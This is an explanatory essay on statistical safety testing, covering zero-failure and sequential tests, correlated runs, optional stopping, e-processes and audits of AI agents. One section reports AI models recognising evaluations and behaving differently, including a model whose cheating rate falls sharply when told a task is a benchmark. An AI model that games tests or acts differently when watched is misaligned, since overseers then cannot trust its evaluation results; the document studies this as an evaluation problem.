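Suppose a tester writes 30 road scenarios, simulates each ten times with small variations, and counts 300 runs. The table shows how often three systems that each fail in 1% of runs overall would complete all 300 runs without a failure.

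| Where the failures occur | 30 scenarios, ten runs each | 300 scenarios, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 1% of the time | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% of scenarios fail half the time, the rest never | 55% | 4.9% |
| 1% of scenarios fail every time, the rest never | 74% | 4.9% |

In the last row, the ten runs of a scenario always agree, so the tester has only 30 independent results. If all 30 are safe, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below 9.5%. The same can happen when a tester samples ten responses to each of 30 prompts from a language model.

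If the tester has to repeat scenarios, they can score each scenario by the share of its runs that failed and treat that score as one observation in the adapted SPRT. This keeps the false-pass risk at 5% even if all ten runs of a scenario have the same result, but passing a system takes at least 332 scenarios.

Runs can also be related even when none of them is repeated, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons. A failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a driverless car to make a series of mistakes, and an aircraft that flies into bad weather may stay in it for some time.

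A companion paper by Salako and Zhao (2022), *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, uses a model with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the runs are independent. Otherwise the probability of n safe runs is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p ÷ (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For a system at the 1% limit, this gives:

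| λ | Average length of a series of failures | Chance of 299 safe runs | Safe runs needed for a 5% false-pass risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1.01 | 4.95% | 299 |
| 50% | 2 | 22% | 591 |
| 90% | 10 | 73% | 2,956 |
| 100% | endless | 99% | no number is enough |

Clustering leaves the overall failure rate at 1% but creates long stretches without failures, and a test can easily fall within one of them. The SPRT is about as vulnerable as the fixed-sample test. The system reaches run 326 without a failure, and so passes, 19% of the time when λ is 50% and 71% of the time when λ is 90%.

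A tester rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao let an assessor state only the probability that the runs are correlated. They then calculate the lowest posterior confidence consistent with that statement. Their main example is the protection system of a nuclear power station, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. An assessor might be 63% confident before testing that the system meets the limit. If the assessor assumes the runs are independent, this confidence rises to 95% after 20,000 safe demands and to near certainty after a million. If the assessor instead gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, the lowest consistent confidence peaks at about 83%, after around 22,000 safe demands, and falls to about 17% after a million.

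Success can lower confidence because, in the worst case, the 5% belongs entirely to bad systems with λ = 100%, which pass every test if they pass the first. A million safe demands are no evidence against such systems but strong evidence against ordinary good ones, since even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed by then. Salako and Zhao interpret the decline in confidence as a warning that the tests may be too easy or that failures may be going undetected. This reading seems right, because few real systems have perfectly correlated results. The decline also depends on the prior, which assigns no probability to a system without any faults. Salako and Zhao report that in preliminary work, allowing for a faultless system brought the result much closer to the one that assumes independence.

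Allowing for negative correlation, where failures tend to be spread out, made no noticeable difference when all tests were safe. Salako and Zhao report that in some cases a few failures left an assessor more confident than no failures did. This can happen, for example, when a failure followed by a success rules out perfect correlation.

Sometimes the method of drawing runs makes them dependent. Gyori, Paulin and Palaniappan (2014), in *Probabilistic verification of partially observable dynamical systems*, tested a model of a biochemical signalling pathway whose reaction rates are known only from noisy measurements. Nobody can draw rates independently from the posterior given those measurements for such a model, so they used a Markov chain, which makes a small random change to the current rates and accepts or rejects it depending partly on how well the new rates fit the data. Successive draws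 resemble each other, and after a rejection the rates stay the same, so the test counts an identical simulation again. Gyori and colleagues adapted both a fixed-sample test and a sequential test to such draws, using error bounds that allow for the dependence, so dependence is not a reason to prefer either kind of test.

### Simulated conditions and real ones

Ghosh and colleagues require only that the tester can draw runs from the right distribution, but this is the hardest requirement to meet for a system that will operate in the real world.

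In the experiments, all permitted sequences of met and missed deadlines are equally likely, so the average run misses about 43% of its deadlines if up to three misses in a row are allowed. A processor that misses only 1% of its deadlines would produce very different runs, and the bound from these experiments would probably be too loose for it.

The bound can also be too tight. Suppose a car leaves its lane only if the pattern "three misses, then one deadline met" occurs five times in a row. Uniform sampling produces this in about one run in 7,000, so there is a more than 80% chance that it never appears in a round of 1,287 runs. On a real processor, a background task that occasionally overloads the machine might cause the same pattern in 2% of runs. The claim that at least 99% of runs stay within the bound would then be false for the car, even though it was true for the simulation.

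Gietelink and colleagues show how much the verdict can depend on the assumed distribution. They simulated a cruise controller that can brake at no more than 2.5 m/s². The controlled car follows 40 metres behind another car, with both travelling at 30 m/s. A run fails if the driver would have to step in to prevent a collision. Field tests had suggested that about 95% of runs should succeed.

| Assumed behaviour of the car in front | Runs without a collision |
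|---|---|
| Brakes at a constant rate, anywhere from 0 to 10 m/s² with equal probability | 30% |
| Acceleration normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s², roughly as in field tests | 97.8% |
| The same, but with varying initial speeds and distances | 86.8% |

The controller is the same in every row, but it meets the 95% requirement only in the second. Even in that row, raising the standard deviation from 1.5 to 2 m/s² would lower the success rate to about 93%. More simulations can't show which row describes real traffic.

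*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* therefore defines the failure probability over the distribution of scenarios in actual use, and suggests comparing a simulator's results with results from the road. In its made-up example, the near-miss rate is 3.4% in 500 road scenarios and 2.25% in 2,000 simulated ones, so the simulator fails the comparison. After an improvement, it produces near misses in 58 of 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. The road rate is less certain, because the 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with anything from about 1.8% to 5%, and the comparison tolerated a difference of two percentage points between simulator and road.

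### Testing difficult scenarios on purpose

A tester may deliberately make difficult conditions more common in the test than in use, because ordinary runs so rarely lead to failure. This is legitimate if the tester knows how much more common they are and corrects for the difference.

Suppose 2% of a car's real drives are in fog, but half of 1,000 test runs are. The car fails in ten of the 500 foggy runs and one of the 500 clear ones. The raw failure rate is 1.1%, but the estimate for real use is

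0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.24%.

Most of this comes from the single failure in clear weather. More foggy runs would not make the estimate much more precise, even though nearly all the failures happened in fog.

Importance sampling does the same with a continuous range of conditions. The tester draws runs from an artificial distribution and multiplies each result by a weight. The weight is the probability density of the run's conditions in real use divided by their density in the test. Gietelink and colleagues applied this method to the second row of their cruise-control experiment. They made hard braking so common that about 58% of test runs were dangerous, instead of about 2%. The weighted estimate was again 97.8%, with a variance 3.5 times smaller, so 100 weighted runs gave about the same precision as 350 ordinary ones.

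Concentrating runs on difficult cases can also shorten a zero-failure test, but only if the tester knows which cases are difficult. Suppose engineers have proved that another controller never fails when the car in front brakes at less than 3 m/s². With the same artificial distribution, no failure can then have a weight above 0.554. A controller that fails in 1% of real situations must therefore fail in at least 1% ÷ 0.554 = 1.8% of test runs, so 165 safe runs are enough instead of 299. Without that proof, failures might also occur under very gentle braking, where weights reach 5.3 because the artificial distribution makes such situations rarer than they really are. The test would then need about 1,600 safe runs.

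The correction also needs known probabilities. If an engineer or an optimisation program picks the scenarios that look most dangerous, there are no weights to apply, so nobody can convert the number of failures into a failure probability.

### A software update halfway through

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of runs, and after 150 of its 299 planned runs the developer installs an update that raises its failure probability to 1%. The new version is tested in only 149 runs, and the whole series has a 19% chance of containing no failure. If the update comes after 280 runs, the chance is 62%. An SPRT that keeps its score after an update has the same problem, since the new version starts with the score from the old version's runs.

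The zero-failure test still gives a valid bound on the average failure probability over the runs performed. If the failure probability varies between independent runs, the chance of no failures is never higher than it would be if every run had the average probability. But in this example, half of the runs used a version that nobody will use again.

The simplest remedy is to start counting again after each update. Salako and Zhao's correlation model assumes that p stays constant, so it cannot represent software updates, as they note. The environment can change too. A car tested before a city rebuilds its junctions may have a different failure probability afterwards, even with the same software.

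### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. Its failure probability in tests then differs from its failure probability in use, even if the tester has copied real conditions almost perfectly. Checking for this requires observing the model in use, which may be getting harder. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), testing before release indicates that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

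A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. The AI company Anthropic has looked for signs that such suspicion changes behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. A tester would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a failure rate.

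One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

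The difference can also go the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure did change the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what was being tested. A tester therefore can't assume that test results are too favourable and just add a safety margin.

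A tester who knew the ratio between the probabilities of failure in use and in tests could allow for it. Suppose a model fails 34 times in use for every 7 times in the same number of test runs, as Fable 5.2's cheating rates would suggest if they applied elsewhere. To show that it fails in less than 1% of real runs, the tester would have to show a failure rate below 0.21% in tests, which takes 1,454 safe runs instead of 299. But if a model recognises every test and never misbehaves in one, it will pass any number of runs, whether or not the tester fixes that number beforehand.

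## Do the guarantees survive early looks, failures and repeated tests?

A fixed-sample test limits the false-pass risk of a single attempt, so its guarantee doesn't cover a developer who repeats the test until the system passes. Suppose a system is exactly at the safety limit and each attempt has a 5% false-pass risk. If the developer may make ten independent attempts and needs only one pass, the system will pass with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

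Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that a system allowed to repeat the same test indefinitely will eventually pass, whatever its failure probability. Suppose the tester in the running example starts a new count of 299 runs after every failure. A system that fails in 1% of its runs then passes after about 1,900 runs on average, and one that fails in 2% passes after about 21,000.

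Choosing among many candidates has the same effect. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) is about choosing settings for a finished AI model, such as how random its answers are. If ten settings are all at the limit and each takes one test at 5%, there is again a 40% chance that at least one passes. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore want the guarantee to cover the whole set of selected settings, by limiting either the chance that the set contains any bad setting or the expected share of bad ones.

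### Extending a test after a failure

A tester who sees one failure in 299 runs may be tempted to add another 174, because one failure in 473 runs would have been a pass under a different plan. Each plan in the table has a false-pass risk of 5% on its own, but a tester who moves from one to the next gives a bad system several chances:

| The tester is willing to go on to | Chance that a system at the 1% limit passes somewhere on the way |
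|---|---|
| 299 runs, no failures | 5.0% |
| 473 runs, at most one failure | 7.6% |
| 628 runs, at most two failures | 9.3% |
| 773 runs, at most three failures | 10.7% |

The risk grows more slowly than with independent attempts because successive checks share most of their data. In *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, Sanborn and Hills give figures for an ordinary significance test meant to reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. It does so 14% of the time with five looks at the data, 19% with ten, 32% with fifty and 100% with unlimited looks.

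Only looks that can end in a pass cause this problem. Giving up early lowers the risk of a wrong approval, as Zhou and Ji (2023) note for drug trials in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*.

### A loop that tests one bound after another

To find a bound on a controller's deviation, Ghosh and colleagues test a candidate bound, raise it after each counterexample, and test it again on new runs until it passes a round. The error rate they state applies to a single round.

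Call a bound bad if more than 1% of runs exceed it. Because every round uses new runs, a bad bound has at most a probability α of surviving its round, whatever happened before. Adding up the rounds gives

P(the loop accepts a bad bound) ≤ number of rounds × α.

With α = 5%, this sum reaches 50% after ten rounds, which is too high for a useful guarantee. With 1,287 runs per round, a bad bound passes a given round with probability at most 0.99¹²⁸⁷, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The sum is then at most 0.24% after a thousand rounds and stays below 5% for more than 20,000 rounds.

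A tester who cannot run such long rounds can divide α among them. If there will be at most ten rounds, each can get a tenth of the 5%, which requires 528 safe runs per round. If the number of rounds is unknown, round r can get α ÷ (r(r + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than α. The first three rounds then get a half, a sixth and a twelfth of α, and need 368, 477 and 546 safe runs. The tenth needs 766.

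For this loop, even the undivided sum is too pessimistic. Suppose 4% of runs exceed the current bound. The counterexample that ends the round is a random draw from those runs and sets the new bound, so on average about 2% of runs exceed it. Starting from a guess based on 50 runs, the loop tests at most 1.2 bad bounds on average before it reaches a good one. The total risk is therefore at most 1.2 × α, however many rounds follow. If deviations vary continuously, the risk with rounds of 299 runs is about 1.1%, because most of the bad bounds are far from the limit and easy to reject.

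This protection exists because each counterexample raises the bound. A team that instead keeps adjusting the controller until a version passes lacks this protection, so it should divide α among its tests.

### The dispute over Bayesian optional stopping

Suppose a tester starts with the uniform prior and passes the system as soon as the posterior probability that it is bad falls below 5%. This rule is nearly the same as the extended test described above, except that every pass comes one run earlier. If the tester gives up after run 772, a system at the limit has a 10.8% chance of passing. A frequentist would say the test does not meet its guarantee, but many Bayesians see nothing wrong with it.

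In the Bayesian argument, the likelihood of k failures in n runs is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the probability of failure on each run. The decision to stop at run n depends only on the results seen so far, so it adds no factor that involves p. Bayes' theorem therefore gives the same posterior whether the tester planned n runs or stopped there because the results looked good. In 1963, Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote that one may collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience".

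In *Optional stopping*, Rouder (2014) used simulation to check whether posterior odds remain accurate when experiments can stop early. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations, and calculated the posterior odds for each experiment. Among those with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for "no effect", 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The odds still matched the actual ratios when each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. In a related simulation, stopping as soon as the p-value of an ordinary significance test fell below 5% raised the test's false positive rate to 11.5%.

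The same holds in the running example. If someone draws systems at random from the uniform prior and applies the 95% rule, just under 5% of the systems that pass are bad, no matter when they pass.

But real systems are not drawn from the uniform prior. In *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) accept Rouder's result but question its value when the prior is a convenient default. They simulated a test of whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat from one metre. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the posterior odds were accurate with or without optional stopping. But when they fixed the true average at 1.3 metres, the odds were slightly off for a fixed sample and much further off with optional stopping, because tests that stopped early overstated the evidence for an effect.

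This could affect a safety test, for example one of the 1,000 candidate systems from the first section. Of these, 900 fail in 1% of runs and 100 fail in 0.1%, but the tester doesn't know this and uses the uniform prior.

| Test | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict after 772 runs, at most three failures | 45 | 99 | 31% |
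| Pass as soon as the posterior reaches 95%, give up after run 772 | 97 | 99 | 49% |

The tester believes that every passing system has at least a 95% chance of being good. The prior makes this belief wrong in both rows, but stopping early makes the error much larger.

A Bayesian can fairly answer that the tester should have used a better prior. A tester who knew the mix of candidates would not pass a system until it had completed 569 runs without a failure, and could check after every run without being misled. Rouder gives a similar answer about poor hypotheses. In one simulation, the two hypotheses were a small positive effect and a small negative effect, but the true effect was zero. A researcher who stopped only when the odds favoured a positive effect was twice as likely to reach 10 to 1 for it as 10 to 1 against. Rouder says posterior odds between two badly wrong models contain no useful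 information anyway.

This answer is weaker for default priors, because people who use them often don't believe them. The Jeffreys prior for a coin's probability of heads makes a value within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as likely as a value between 0.49 and 0.51. Under this prior, it is favourable to accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the probability is in the first range and loses a dollar if it is in the second. When De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior whether they would accept this bet, most said no.

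The Jeffreys prior also depends on the stopping rule, so a tester who uses it cannot treat the stopping rule as irrelevant. A zero-failure test passes the same systems whether the tester completes all the runs or stops at the first failure. But the prior gives more weight to low failure probabilities when the tester stops at the first failure, because systems that rarely fail then complete more runs than systems that often fail.

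Some Bayesian tests keep a frequentist guarantee under optional stopping. If the null hypothesis is a single value, such as "the coin is fair", and it is true, the Bayes factor against it has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that this guarantee can fail when the null hypothesis covers a range, such as "p is at least 1%". A lower threshold also weakens the guarantee. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) reports a simulation by Kruschke in which a Bayes factor test wrongly rejected a fair coin just over 20% of the time, while the rate for repeated significance tests rose toward 100%. Since the null hypothesis was a single value, the Bayes factor threshold must have been below 5.

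Zhou and Ji find that people who disagree about whether to adjust Bayesian trials for early looks often have different goals. A statistician who wants to control the false-positive rate has to adjust, while one who fully believes the prior doesn't. Someone who uses Bayesian methods but also wants them to perform well in plausible situations may need to adjust, depending on what those situations are.

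Drug regulators mostly want the false-positive rate controlled. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) confirms that early looks can raise this rate in Bayesian trials. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration emphasises simulating how often a design errs and, where appropriate, adjusting the design's Bayesian rule to meet a conventional limit. In specific cases, the agency and the company may agree to judge the design by Bayesian measures instead.

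A safety tester can make the same adjustment by requiring a higher posterior probability. If the requirement is 98% instead of 95%, a system passes at run 389 with no failures, run 580 with one, run 748 with two or run 905 with three. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then passes 4.6% of the time.

*From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026) finds that a constant probability threshold stops trials much more readily at early looks than the O'Brien–Fleming design, a standard plan that requires very strong evidence at first and less later. It proposes different thresholds for the early and late phases of a trial.

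The choice for a safety test should probably depend on who relies on the result. A company that trusts its own prior can use the posterior to decide whether to continue developing a system, but a regulator also needs to know the false-pass risk.

### What should happen after a failure?

If occasional failures are acceptable, as mildly harmful answers from a language model might be, the tester can continue testing after one if the plan allowed for failures from the start. But a regulator may refuse to approve a system with a known fault, however good its statistics are.

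Littlewood and Wright faced this problem with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. After any failure, the software would have to be repaired. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This seemed cautious because it did not count the demands handled correctly before the failure.

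Littlewood and Wright object that the proposal also ignores the failure itself. If the software fails on the third demand, its developers may have worked badly or the design may be too complicated, and repairing one fault fixes neither problem. They instead keep one running count of demands and failures, start from a uniform prior and assume that a repair changes nothing. To pass, the software needs a total of 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one or 8,402 with two. After a failure on demand 1,000, it must handle another 5,635 correctly, more than the 4,602 in the original test.

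After a failure on the last demand, however, only 2,033 more are needed. Littlewood and Wright consider this too lenient and prefer to require a high probability that the next several demands will all succeed. They argue that 99% confidence in a limit leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is anywhere above it, with no indication of how bad it might be. If the software must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, the totals become 4,602 with no failures, 9,229 with one and 13,855 with two. Each failure then adds more demands than the whole original test, even if it comes at the end.

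In the running example, after 298 safe runs, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that p is below 1% and a 95.22% probability that the next 15 runs will all be safe. The table shows how many more safe runs each rule requires after a first failure and how often a system at the limit would pass with at most one failure if the repair changed nothing.

| First failure at run | Repeat the same test | 95% probability that p is below 1% | 95.22% probability that the next 15 runs are safe |
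|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 298 | 462 | 595 |
| 250 | 298 | 222 | 355 |
| 298 | 298 | 174 | 307 |
| **Chance of passing at the limit** | 9.8% | 7.6% | 5.7% |

None of these rules keeps the false-pass risk at its original 5%, and allowing more failures raises it further. In the reactor example, the rule based on the limit starts with a risk of 1%, but allowing up to three failures raises it to about 2.4%. The rule that predicts future runs comes closest to keeping the original risk because it requires so many more test runs after each failure.

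Assuming that repairs change nothing is pessimistic if they work, but too optimistic if a repair introduces a fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rules do not account for this and leave the problem unsolved. If bad repairs are the main worry, the tester should restart the count of safe runs, as after any software update, but with a smaller share of α. Under the schedule above, the original version requires 368 safe runs and the repaired one 477. The count should probably also restart after a neural network is retrained, since retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

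The order of the runs also matters. The reactor's testers found it convenient to run all demands of one type together, such as all the pipe breaks. Littlewood and Wright note that the tester must then complete the whole batch before reaching a verdict, because the first failure in a grouped sequence may not be the first in a random one.

### Evidence as a bet

An e-process lets the tester check the results and stop at any time while keeping the false-pass risk below a fixed limit. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

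Suppose the tester starts with one unit of money and, before each run, stakes all of it on the run being safe. The odds are fair for a system exactly at the 1% limit. If the run is safe, the tester's capital grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.99, and if it fails, the tester loses everything. For a system with failure probability p, the average factor is

(1 − p) × (1 ÷ 0.99) + p × 0 = (1 − p) ÷ 0.99.

This is at most 1 whenever p is 1% or more. If the system is bad, the tester therefore cannot get richer on average, whatever stopping rule they use. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to define an e-process for audits of AI models.

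Now let the tester pass the system as soon as the capital reaches 20. Every pass leaves the tester with at least 20 units, but the average over all outcomes is at most 1. So

20 × P(pass) ≤ 1,

and a bad system passes at most 5% of the time. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which says that an e-process has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α if the null hypothesis is true.

The capital is 19.99 after 298 safe runs and 20.19 after 299, so the system passes at run 299. A single failure makes a pass impossible. The zero-failure test is therefore equivalent to betting all the capital on there being no failure.

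A tester who stakes less keeps some money after a failure but earns less from each safe run. If the tester always stakes a share f of the capital, a safe run multiplies it by 1 + f ÷ 99 and a failure multiplies it by 1 − f. The table shows when the capital reaches 20:

| Share staked on each run | Capital kept after a failure | Passes with no failures at run | With one failure | With two failures |
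|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 299 | never | never |
| 90% | 10% | 332 | 587 | 842 |
| 75% | 25% | 397 | 582 | 767 |
| 50% | 50% | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Starting capital spread evenly over all shares from 0 to 100% | varies | 449 | 683 | 882 |

Staking 90% gives exactly the SPRT's likelihood ratio for comparing failure probabilities of 0.1% and 1%. This stake also makes capital grow fastest in the long run if the system fails in 0.1% of runs. A tester who expects a slightly worse system should stake less.

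The last row is for a tester who doesn't want to choose a single stake. Spreading the capital over many stakes is equivalent to averaging the likelihood over a prior on good systems, so the result is a Bayes factor. It compares the good systems with a single value, p = 1%, instead of the average over all bad systems that Zuliani and colleagues use. Its guarantee therefore covers every system at or above the limit, and a wrong prior only makes the test take longer.

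*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) presents a test of this kind for companies that compare versions of a website. The people running these comparisons watched the results continuously and stopped when they liked them. With 10,000 observations, this could more than double the rate of false positives. The researchers thought users were right to want early answers, so they changed the statistics to allow them. In their simulations, spreading the bets over a range ten times too wide or too narrow made tests less than 5% longer on average. When the range was wrong by a factor of 1,000, tests took twice as long.

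The tester must fix each stake before seeing the run it applies to. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 10,000 series of up to 500 flips of a fair coin, stopping each series if the evidence for a biased coin reached 20. A likelihood ratio that always compared the fair coin with one that had a 65% chance of heads gave a false alarm in 4.2% of the series. A ratio that broke this rule by using whichever bias best fitted the flips so far gave a false alarm in 22.5%.

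E-processes also make it easy to continue someone else's test, even if nobody planned to. If one laboratory stops with a capital of 5, another can start from there with new runs of the same system and needs only to multiply it by four to reach 20. However, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that no such test can beat the best fixed-sample test at a sample size chosen in advance.

If a tester loses the whole starting unit, stakes another and aims for 20 again, the guarantee limits the false-pass risk only to 10%, because two units have gone into the betting. This is close to the 9.8% risk from repeating the zero-failure test once. To keep the risk at 5%, the tester has to set aside part of the original unit at the start. If half a unit is staked on the first version, it has to grow forty-fold to reach 20, which takes 368 safe runs, the same number as in the first round of the schedule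 that divides α.

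## How are sequential tests used on AI models and agents?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Each run costs money, whereas a simulator can run a controller thousands of times for almost nothing. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

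Scoring the runs can cost even more. If a program can't check an answer, an expert has to read it. Zhou and colleagues note that practitioners often build test suites of only 10 to 50 cases. Practitioners also tend to choose the next case based on earlier results. For example, a tester who sees a model get a chemistry question wrong will try more chemistry questions. The share of failures in the tests then no longer estimates the probability of failure in use.

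### Has the agent got worse?

Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, checks whether an agent still works after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. It applies the SPRT to the agent's success rate on a scenario. The null hypothesis is that the agent still succeeds at least as often as required, and the alternative is that its success rate has dropped by at least a chosen amount. With this null, α limits the chance of failing an agent that still works, and β limits the chance of passing one that has got worse by that amount.

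In the worked example, a good agent succeeds in 90% of runs and a bad one in 80%, with a false-fail risk of 5% and a false-pass risk of 10%. Each success changes the score by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = −0.118 and each failure by ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = +0.693. The agent passes at −2.251 and fails at +2.890. Wald's formula then gives the expected number of runs:

- Good agent: −1.994 ÷ −0.0367 = 54 runs
- Bad agent: 2.376 ÷ 0.0444 = 54 runs

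| | Published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test | 109 | 109 |
| SPRT, agent succeeds 90% of the time | 52 | 54 |
| SPRT, agent succeeds 80% of the time | 34 | 54 |

The figure of 109 is correct for an exact test that fails the agent if it has 17 or more failures, although the formula cited for it gives 190. The SPRT therefore saves about half the runs in both cases, and the published saving of 69% on bad agents is wrong.

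The measured saving was larger. Bhardwaj tested four models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, and repeated each combination 25 times. The fixed test used 100 runs and cost 29 cents on average. The SPRT used 22 runs every time and cost 6 cents, a saving of 78%.

Each SPRT stopped after 22 runs, the earliest possible point, because every agent succeeded in every run. A fixed-sample test that allows no failures and requires a success rate above 90%, with a false-pass risk of 10%, also takes 22 runs, and a tester can start them all at once. The experiment can't show how often the SPRT detects an agent that has got worse, because none had. Bhardwaj is preparing experiments with deliberately damaged agents.

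AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of runs, which are lists of numbers such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. This comparison detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while the pass-or-fail tests detected none. But a change in behaviour, such as writing longer answers, doesn't necessarily make an agent less safe. Bhardwaj reports savings of 100% for a further version, which needs no new runs because it analyses only recorded ones. Bhardwaj acknowledges that recordings can't show whether a new version of the agent has got worse, because nobody has run it yet.

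Another option, the "warm start", gives the SPRT a head start based on earlier results. In the worked example, a head start of half the distance to a pass could raise the risk of passing a bad new version from about 10% to as much as 32%. This makes it a poor choice for a test meant to find out whether the new version is bad.

Testing an agent on many scenarios raises the chance of failing a good one. If an agent must pass 50 scenarios and each has a 5% false-fail risk, a good agent has a 92% chance of failing at least one. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence before it fails an agent. If each scenario's false-fail risk is set to 0.1%, the SPRT takes about 62 runs on a good agent, little more than at 5%, but about 133 on a bad one.

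### An auditor who chooses the next case

The SPRT in AgentAssay repeats one scenario, so it does not help a tester who wants to move on to whatever looks most suspicious. The audits designed by Zhou and colleagues allow this. They look for a failure mode, which they define as a group of inputs that is large enough to matter (at least 5% of all inputs in their experiments) and on which the model's success rate is below a threshold. They test two null hypotheses at once:

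- **The model's null:** there is no failure mode.
- **The auditor's null:** within a budget of m observations, this auditor will home in on groups that really are failure modes, and will stay with them.

Before each observation, the auditor names a group and then draws a case from it at random. Suppose the threshold is 83% and the auditor bets that the model succeeds only 60% of the time on the chosen group. A correct answer multiplies the evidence by 0.60 ÷ 0.83 = 0.72, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.40 ÷ 0.17 = 2.35. If the model's null hypothesis is true, its success rate is at least 83% in every group, so the evidence cannot grow on average, however the auditor chooses the groups. This makes the evidence an e-process. The model fails the audit when the evidence reaches 20, and a model without failure modes fails at most 5% of the time.

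The guarantee depends on drawing prompts at random from a group. If an auditor hand-picks a prompt known to be difficult, a wrong answer is little evidence about the other 5% of inputs.

The second e-process accumulates evidence that the model succeeds more often than the threshold, and starts only at observation m. Zhou and colleagues prove that this wait is unavoidable. The auditor might still find a failure mode until the budget runs out, so no valid test can reject the auditor's null before then with a probability above its permitted error rate. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20. Each test can use the full 5% error rate because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

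In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a set of difficult science questions to simulate models that had become worse at chemistry. Auditors that learned from each answer found the weakness much more often than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. The best version of the test also estimated the failure rate as it ran, and spread its bets over possible starting points in case the auditor needed time to learn. An auditor that already knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 observations.

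The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories. They agreed with the system 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. With the threshold at 83%, the learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. The system can fail the audit despite an overall success rate above the threshold, because the audit tests how it performs on its worst groups.

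A verdict after 20 observations is plausible if the failure mode is severe. Suppose the threshold is an 83% success rate and the model succeeds 60% of the time on one group. An auditor who bets on that group at the right rate needs about 20 observations on average. If the model succeeds 75% of the time on the group, the auditor needs about 147. These figures exclude the observations spent searching for the group.

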